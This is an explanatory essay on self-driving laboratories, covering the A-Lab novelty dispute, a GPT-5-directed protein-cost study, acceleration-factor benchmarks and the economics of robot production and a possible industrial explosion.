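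Adam could start more than 1,000 experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its results supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. Published papers already contained strong evidence for six others, but it was missing from Adam's database. Adam's builders checked some of its conclusions by hand and confirmed that three genes were linked to one of the enzymes. They described the new knowledge as modest but not trivial. Adam could run unattended for a few days, though they advised keeping a technician nearby.

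The University of Liverpool's mobile robot looked for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) reports that the robot ran 688 experiments in eight days while adjusting ten variables. The best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with, but this doesn't show how they compare with the best known catalysts.

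The robot was reliable. Burger and colleagues report that the whole system processed 5,201 samples between May and July 2019, and that its error rate fell from 1.5% to less than 0.5% per sample. The robot itself caused only three of the errors. People restocked the vials, and cameras recorded every station around the clock.

According to ChemistryViews, the researchers estimated that a person might need months for a similar study, but the system took about two years to set up. If each eight-day search replaced three months of manual work, the team would need about nine searches to recover the set-up time. The researchers expected other laboratories to adapt the system much faster. Andrew Cooper, who led the project, told Chemistry World that adding an instrument to a fixed automated line can take a year, which is one reason to use a mobile robot.

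### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The claim made the lab famous, but its developers later withdrew it.

The laboratory tested 355 recipes, or about 21 a day, and 37% of them produced the target. Most of the successes did not depend on learning from earlier results, because recipes modelled on published ones worked for 35 of the 41 compounds. The feedback loop produced the other six and improved the yield of three more. Of the 17 compounds the laboratory failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Szymanski and colleagues obtained two more targets by regrinding some of these samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, steps that were not available to the A-Lab's software.

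Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected to the A-Lab's claims soon after they were published. He and other chemists then examined every claimed product and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Leeman and colleagues mainly objected that about two thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The A-Lab's targets were all ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. In a disordered crystal, two elements can share the same positions at random. Chemists can't always tell the two kinds apart with X-rays, because elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter them similarly. The critics also found that the software had fitted many of the X-ray patterns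 badly.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could have analysed the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a chemist who was not involved in either study, thought that the work deserved publication but that a knowledgeable person was still needed to identify what the A-Lab had made.

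In January 2026, the developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, published *Author Correction*, explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, and not necessarily to science. They changed "novel materials" in the original paper's title to "inorganic materials". They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, then analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the new analysis. On these figures, the A-Lab made 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

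The correction shows that the critics were right about novelty. The two sides still disagree strongly about identification, since Leeman and colleagues thought the software had misidentified the large majority of the products. Even if all 36 identifications are right, the experiment only tested making compounds, not finding uses for them.

The critics had few complaints about the machines, which mixed and heated the powders as intended. The laboratory was weaker at interpreting the results, and better AI could improve that without robots. In some cases, though, the laboratory would need another instrument, because even a perfect analysis of the X-ray pattern would not be enough.

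The A-Lab has since moved on to battery materials. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If it still ran 21 experiments a day, as it did in 2023, the human in that comparison would run only one every five days. Someone who filled a furnace with eight samples at a time could do much better. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots often can't recover, so the system alerts a graduate student, who can look through the cameras and try to fix the problem remotely.

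### Cheaper proteins from a cloud laboratory

The largest published demonstration of an AI system directing a laboratory comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They used GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, to reduce the cost of making proteins without living cells. This cell-free method combines the contents of broken-open bacteria, called lysate, with a mixture of chemicals and DNA that encodes the protein.

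In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures, each repeated four times. Ginkgo's machines dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 then analysed the data and designed the next round. The six rounds covered 29,527 mixtures, and the whole project tested about 36,000.

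The best mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 another team had reported. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors.

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the improvement. Ginkgo's staff wrote the machines' procedures, prepared and loaded the materials, and corrected stock solutions that were dispensing unevenly. They also improved the lysate and the DNA between rounds. From the fourth round, GPT-5 could search the internet and read the other team's paper. Results improved sharply in that round, but so many things had changed that nobody can say how much each contributed.

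The cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,280. Based on a rough calculation from the published costs, about five sixths of that saving came from using less lysate and DNA. GPT-5 did not choose those amounts, because the procedure used the same amounts in every reaction. But it had to find chemicals that worked well with the smaller amounts, and it suggested several useful ingredients before seeing the other team's paper.

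The result is useful but narrow. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six reached a level that was visible in a standard test. Incubation usually took 20 hours, so it accounted for only five days of the six-month project if all the plates in each of the six rounds were incubated together. The rest of the time went on other work, including preparing materials, running plates through shared machines and improving the procedure. The work sped up, with the last three rounds taking only two of the six months.

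### Newer results

The Liverpool group has since built a robot for process chemistry, which adapts small laboratory reactions for manufacturing. *The Mobile Robotic Process Chemist* (Brass, Veeramani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot's yields and purity match those of a human chemist. From the timings, the researchers project that in an industrial setting, a robot running several reactors could complete up to 12 times as many reactions a week as a person. Working 168 hours a week instead of 40 would account for a factor of about four, and running several reactors for the other factor of three.

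Other projects aim to reduce the human work of choosing and setting up experiments. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* tested an AI agent that selects and interprets chemical measurements within limits people set. Chemists confirmed the agent's readings of the data and its judgements about which experiments had failed, the kind of analysis that went wrong at the A-Lab.

*Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes an AI system that works out which capabilities a laboratory lacks, then plans the layout, writes the controls and practises the robots' movements in simulation. In a test reported in October 2026, the system set up and ran an experiment on quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them. The experiment had 96 samples and 19 robotic stages. People set the goal and approved the plans. The developers have not yet tested whether reusing the new capabilities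 saves engineering work in later experiments.

Even when software plans an experiment correctly, the equipment cannot always carry it out. According to R&D World, a system called AutoLabs could load correct instructions for four of five test experiments, but the robot could fully carry out only two.

The range of chemistry done by self-driving laboratories is still widening. NC State University's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (June 2026) describes a laboratory that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions for better ways to make industrial chemicals.

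### The acceleration factor

Researchers often measure the benefit of choosing experiments well with the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the automated method needs

The acceleration factor compares how many measurements two methods need to reach the same result. In a simulation based on stored data, the agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* found the best reaction conditions at about its seventh measurement, while measuring in random order took 14.5 on average. The agent's acceleration factor was about 2.

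*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies with 63 comparisons of various kinds. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The table gives some examples.

| What the software improved | Reference method | Source of the data | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature for making a material | A person's choices | Simulation | 1.3 |
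| Stability of a film | Regular grid | New experiments | 2.5 |
| Conductivity of a battery electrolyte | Random choices | Past experiments | 6 |
| Toughness of a structure | Regular grid | New experiments | 18 |
| Light emission from quantum dots | Evenly spread choices | New experiments | 37.5 |
| Conductivity and processing temperature of a metal film | Random choices | Model based on past experiments | 100 |

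The median is not a good estimate of how much faster laboratories would become. Most studies compare the software with random choices, which few scientists would make. Only seven of the 33 acceleration factors that the review lists come from new physical experiments that tested both methods. Laboratories that found little benefit may also have been less likely to publish a comparison.

There is little direct evidence on how the software compares with people, and the results vary. When only one temperature could be adjusted, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. In a study of battery electrolytes, even choosing at random took slightly fewer experiments than a person needed. The most informative comparison involved 50 expert chemists and a reaction with ten variables. The chemists did better in the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken them by the fifteenth.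 Within 50 experiments, it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

The factor also depends on the target both methods have to reach. For the structure in the table, the software was 18 times as efficient when the target was the best design from the grid, and 56 times as efficient when the target was the software's own best design.

Adesiji and colleagues find that acceleration tends to increase with the number of variables, because good combinations become harder to find by chance. They also find that the software's advantage over random choices usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable. A laboratory that could afford to test almost every combination would gain little from choosing the order well.

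### Why fewer experiments may not save time or money

Suppose each experiment takes five days: one to choose it, one to prepare it, two for the reaction and one to measure the result. If a self-driving laboratory made choosing, preparing and measuring instant, the reaction would still take two days, so the cycle would be at most 2.5 times as fast.

Suppose also that the software has the median acceleration factor, needing ten experiments where the reference method needs 60. The total saving depends on how many experiments can run at once. The table assumes that people can prepare and measure a whole batch in the same time as a single sample.

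| How the laboratory works | Days needed |
|---|---|
| 60 experiments by hand, one at a time | 300 |
| 60 experiments by hand, ten at a time | 30 |
| 60 experiments by hand, all at once | 5 |
| 10 experiments in a self-driving laboratory, one at a time | 20 |

The self-driving laboratory is 15 times as fast as people who do one experiment at a time, but only a quarter as fast as people who can do all 60 together, because it waits to learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. Many laboratories compromise by choosing experiments in small batches, as the Liverpool robot did.

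The money saved varies just as much. Equipping a laboratory costs about $800,000, according to the earlier estimate. If each experiment costs $100, avoiding 50 of them saves $5,000, so the laboratory would need 160 such projects to recover its cost. If each experiment costs $10,000, two projects would be enough.

Replacing workers may not save much of the remaining cost. Smith and colleagues say that chemicals and consumables, such as plastic plates, account for most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. If these materials stayed as expensive, they would limit how far research could speed up, as in Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory with a fixed budget. Laboratories could learn more for the same money by using smaller samples or choosing more informative experiments.

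### What universities, companies and governments are building

Canada has one of the largest public programmes. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026) counts 50 self-driving laboratories at the University of Toronto, where the consortium is based. The consortium has finished the third year of a seven-year government grant and is setting up seven facilities for outside users. Its director says it is still in the build phase.

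The consortium already reports results, including better catalysts for producing hydrogen and new fatty particles for delivering drugs. It also says that a spin-off company finds cooling fluids for data centres about 100 times as fast as conventional methods. Like the A-Lab's similar figure, this one depends on which conventional method is used for comparison.

Several newer laboratories have so far announced more about their purpose than their discoveries. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany has a platform meant to investigate thousands of variants of materials for thin-film solar cells, according to *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development*. *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026) describes another at the University of Nottingham that combines robotics and AI. By its own account, the chemical company Evonik is dramatically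 accelerating its work on drug development with AI, 3D printing and automated experiments.

Sisson reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is building a supercomputer called Doudna, partly to connect AI tools with scientific instruments and data across the US Department of Energy. It could help existing laboratories share results and plan experiments, but it would not do the physical work.

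### Which experiments the machines can do

The objection that research needs physical experiments is weakest where samples are small, standard and quick to measure. These conditions already hold in a good deal of chemistry, materials science and work with microbes or cell extracts. In these fields, AI could run many experiments with a few people to supply and repair the machines.

Self-driving laboratories help much less with research that takes place outside a laboratory or depends on something large:

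- Drug trials still need patients and take years, though better laboratory work can supply better drugs to test.
- Particle accelerators and large telescopes are expensive to build, and researchers already compete for time on them. Automation can use that time better, but making much more of it available requires new instruments.
- Field research has to follow crops, wildlife or the weather where they are, often for at least a season.
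- A process that works in a laboratory may fail in a factory, so engineers test it at larger and larger scales, with equipment that people have to build.

The protein experiments show that small tests can be an unreliable guide to larger ones. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes, but only 0.29 in the tiny wells that the machines used for the search. The volume of liquid was the same, but Smith and colleagues think the tubes let in more oxygen. Several mixtures that did better in the wells did worse in the tubes, so the machines' measurements were not a reliable way to identify the best one. A factory tank would differ from both containers far more than they differ from each other. Liverpool's process-chemistry robot works on this problem, but at well below factory scale.

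These gaps matter for economic growth because many inventions have to pass through at least one of these stages. Finding a hundred times as many promising materials would not lead to a hundred times as many new products if engineers could test only a few at full scale. Better laboratory results could still help them choose the best ones to test.

### Would more laboratories need scarce labour?

Building a self-driving laboratory takes skilled work, but not an enormous amount. Suppose each one takes five people two years (the set-up time of the first Liverpool system) and costs $800,000 to equip. Building 10,000 of them over ten years would occupy about 10,000 people at a time, equivalent to 0.1% of the world's researchers. The equipment would cost $8 billion, about 1% of what the five largest investors in AI infrastructure expect to spend in 2026.

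If one technician could look after eight laboratories, as in the earlier estimate for the A-Lab, running all 10,000 would take 1,250 technicians per shift. More complicated laboratories would need more technicians, and factories would need more workers to make the laboratories' instruments, chemicals and disposable parts. But even ten times as many workers would be a small share of the workforce in a large economy.

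Finding people with the right skills would be harder than finding enough people. Few engineers know both robotics and a particular branch of experimental science, and existing laboratories need their help whenever the experiment changes. If AI can do most of the design and programming, as the self-building laboratory is meant to, many more people could learn the remaining work of assembling, supplying and repairing the machines.

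## Whether automated research would automate physical work next

General-purpose robots could do much of the work of supplying and repairing laboratory machines, and developing such robots is a research problem. If AI speeds up research in general, it should speed up robotics too. Automated research might then lead to these robots, so the economy would not need them beforehand.

In Trammell and Korinek's main model, automating research alone causes only a temporary boom. But they briefly argue that machines able to do every kind of production work are possible in principle, and that faster research would bring them sooner. If these machines arrived during the boom, growth might never fall back to its old rate. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* more boldly predicts that AI better than people at research would soon solve robotics, and that an industrial explosion would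 follow.

### When a robot is worth buying

Trammell and Korinek also show that robots don't have to become cheap. As people get richer, wages rise, and eventually even an expensive robot costs less than the worker it replaces. In their model, firms start buying robots when

capital per worker > price of a robot × α/(1 − α)

Here α is capital's share of income, and the robot can do everything one worker does. With a capital stock of $70 trillion and about 170 million American workers, capital per worker is about $410,000. If α is 40%, a robot that lasted as long as other capital would be worth buying at any price below about $620,000. A research boom that eventually tripled capital per worker would triple that limit.

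The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot, the G1, for about $13,500, but it can't do everything a human worker does. Research might give robots the abilities they lack.

### From a design to millions of robots

| Step | Mainly needs | What automated research could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Designing bodies and control software | Thought | Nearly all of it |
| Collecting training data | Experiments and thought | Building simulators to replace some physical practice |
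| Testing prototypes | Experiments | Choosing tests and diagnosing failures |
| Building factories | Capital and physical labour | Planning and design |
| Mass production | Capital, parts and physical labour | Designs that use fewer scarce parts |

Developers often collect training data for a robot by having a person guide it through a task many times by remote control, then train a model to imitate the recordings. Simulated practice would be much cheaper, but simulators still model contact between objects too poorly for many tasks. Improving them is mostly programming and physics work, which suits the AI that already exists.

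Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that robots have long lacked adequate control rather than capable hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines, so the hardware could evidently do skilled work when a person controlled it. Binder concludes that AI able to do every remote job could also learn to operate robots, because remote work already requires spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control.

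The article condenses a longer series of posts, which also classifies the tasks in an economy devoted to heavy industry. Just over half either need no physical body or would disappear without human workers. Another 6% consist of operating vehicles and machines, and 8% of inspecting or measuring things. The remaining third involve moving around and handling objects, about half of that in factories, where engineers can arrange the work to suit machines. Maintenance and installation are harder to automate because every breakdown is different. By the series' estimate, a few per cent of tasks would be beyond today's hardware even with excellent software, mainly routing cables and working by feel in cramped places.

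The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more sceptical about robot hands. He points out that human dexterity relies on about 17,000 touch sensors in the skin of each hand, which current robots don't try to reproduce. But people with simple hook prostheses farm and weld, so a robot may not need a humanlike hand for most work.

A more serious problem is that Binder's argument assumes AI that can do all remote work. AI that excelled at mathematics and programming might automate much research without being able to do all other remote work. It would then have to help invent better robot control, which could take many rounds of physical testing.

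The table gives rough estimates of how long this might take if robotics advances in step with technology in general, β is 1.5, and research effort grows at its earlier rate after the initial jump.

| Time to capable robots at today's pace | If research starts 32 times as fast | If research starts 7 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.2 years | 5 years |
| 100 years | 7 years | 27 years |

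Both speed-ups come from earlier examples: a thousandfold increase in research effort with λ at 0.5, and the ceiling for laboratories where people still do the manual 30% of their tasks. How far away robotics is matters as much as the speed of research, and it could be closer or further away than either row assumes.

### How fast factories could follow

Once a capable robot exists, people still have to manufacture it. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They ask how fast production could grow if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, assuming that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion without help from robots or superintelligent AI.

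New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, though converting an American car plant can take as little as six to ten months. The scarcest robot parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire current output of these gears would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

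Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If each robot worked around the clock at human speed, 10 million would do the work of about 44 million people. The robots would probably be slower at first and need repairs, so they would do the work of fewer people than that.

People could build the first generation of humanoid robots without help from existing robots. Making 10 million a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Making the parts would take more workers, but one large industrial country could still supply enough.

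### The industrial-explosion estimates

After that, robots could help make more robots. Suppose $100 worth of factories and machines can produce $80 worth of new ones a year, after paying for materials and energy, while $10 worth wears out. If new machines start work immediately and all output is reinvested, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about a year. Today a shortage of workers would stop this process, but robots would do the work instead.

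*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* does this calculation for about 400 American industries, using official tables of what each buys from the others. It adds the cost of computers and of robots at $30,000 each. If its work were worth $30 an hour, a robot would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. The table includes Binder's figure for an economy that consumes half its output, and results from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*.

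| Assumptions | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 2017 production methods, everything reinvested | About a year |
| The same, with robots and computing ten times as expensive | Just over two years |
| 2017 methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Existing or older methods that suit cheap robot labour, everything reinvested | 4–8 months |
| Starting from today's economy, with construction delays and realistic saving | 4–5 years for energy production |

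The last row is slower because today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but too few machine tools and power stations. The second doubling takes only a little over two years.

These calculations hold technology fixed, so the growth they describe doesn't depend on new discoveries and wouldn't slow as ideas get harder to find. But they assume that AI and robots able to do all the work already exist, and the estimate for today's economy also assumes near-perfect planning of investment. They support the claim that robots could transform growth, but they aren't evidence of how soon research would produce such robots.

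Readers of Part 1 questioned whether the supply of advanced chips could double every year. Its author replied that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, but had not examined the industry in detail. Chip production could still be hard to expand, because chip factories depend on specialised machines that take a long time to build.

### People as a bridge

People could do the tasks robots still found difficult. Binder calculates that if people had to do only one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes that workers from the other 19 tasks could all move to the remaining one. An accountant could probably learn to plug in cables, but would take longer to become a good electrician.

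AI could help by directing people's work, as in the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes. For example, a worker with a camera and an earpiece could follow instructions from a system with access to every repair manual. The gain depends partly on how much better the best workers are than average ones. David Manheim commented that Forethought's argument relies too much on assuming that worker quality is normally distributed.

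Suppose output per worker follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. Bringing everyone up to the level of a worker better than 99% of the others would then raise output by about 47%. If the best workers produced five times the average, the possible gain would be much larger. But AI could spread only the part of their advantage that comes from knowledge and planning, not physical abilities such as a steady hand.

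Even a modest gain would help at the start, when a limited number of electricians and machinists would have to build the first robot factories and power stations.

### Which jobs would AI take over first?

In an Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett dispute that research would be automated before most other work. They argue that researchers need a wide range of abilities, including running long projects, coordinating with others and handling equipment, and that AI with all of them could already do most routine jobs. They expect AI to take over much of the work of shop assistants, estate agents and IT staff first, and to greatly accelerate science only afterwards. If they are right, there might be almost no period in which AI had automated research but little else.

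This objection is strongest against the complete automation of research. AI that could run a biology laboratory with robotic hands could presumably do many factory jobs as well. But if research were automated without robots, people would still do the laboratory's physical work, so the AI could be narrower. And if AI took over office work before research, people would still do the building and repairs. The objection therefore casts more doubt on whether research would be automated alone than on whether it would be automated without robots.

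AI use in 2026 only partly fits the order Erdil and Barnett predicted. Computer and mathematical work accounts for roughly 30% of the use of Anthropic's Claude models, compared with 4% of American jobs, according to the company's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026). Transport, food preparation and construction are under-represented. Anthropic's *Economic Research* also reports that physical and social science tasks rose from 6% to 8% of conversations in the nine months after December 2024. These figures come from one company whose products are popular with programmers, and much programming is not research. Using AI for a task also doesn't mean AI has taken over the job.

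AI has had a limited effect on employment so far. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI, which takes time even when the software works. Meanwhile, AI has solved famous mathematical problems and apparently helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Research in mathematics and AI has sped up before the wave of job losses that Erdil and Barnett expected to come first.

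Evidence from inside Anthropic is more favourable to their view. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts. The same general-purpose agents were speeding up research and ordinary office work at the same time. People's attention had become the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

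AI will therefore most likely take over programming and other easily checked thinking first, the rest of office work soon after, and physical work much later. Research would not be the only work automated, but people could still do nearly all the physical work for a long time.

### How long would the interval last?

If automated research leads to capable robots, the question becomes how long the economy would have to do without them. Even robots that work can take years to spread. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a robot company that had grown a great deal after six years but was still far from ubiquitous. It suggests this was because the robots needed to become more reliable and easier to repair, people had to maintain them, and profit margins were low. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but they will take years to replace most human-driven taxis.

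A robot that paid for itself in six weeks would attract far more investment than one with low margins. But the six-week figure is for a robot that can replace a worker completely and rarely breaks down. Early models might do only part of a worker's job and break down often.

The next table adds up the time each stage would take for robots that are 30 years away at today's pace. The research times come from the earlier calculation. The factory times and the faster production time follow Denain and Rivière, while the slower production time is an assumption.

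| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 year | 5 years |
| First factories | 6 months | 2 years |
| Growth to millions of robots a year | 2 years | 5 years |
| Total | 3.5 years | 12 years |

If automated research raised growth from 2% to 5% throughout the interval, as in the earlier example based on Erdil and Barnett's estimate, income would end up 11% higher than otherwise in the fast case and 42% higher in the slow one. If robots were 100 years away at today's pace and research sped up only sevenfold, the interval would last about 34 years, and the same extra growth would make income about 2.7 times as high as otherwise.
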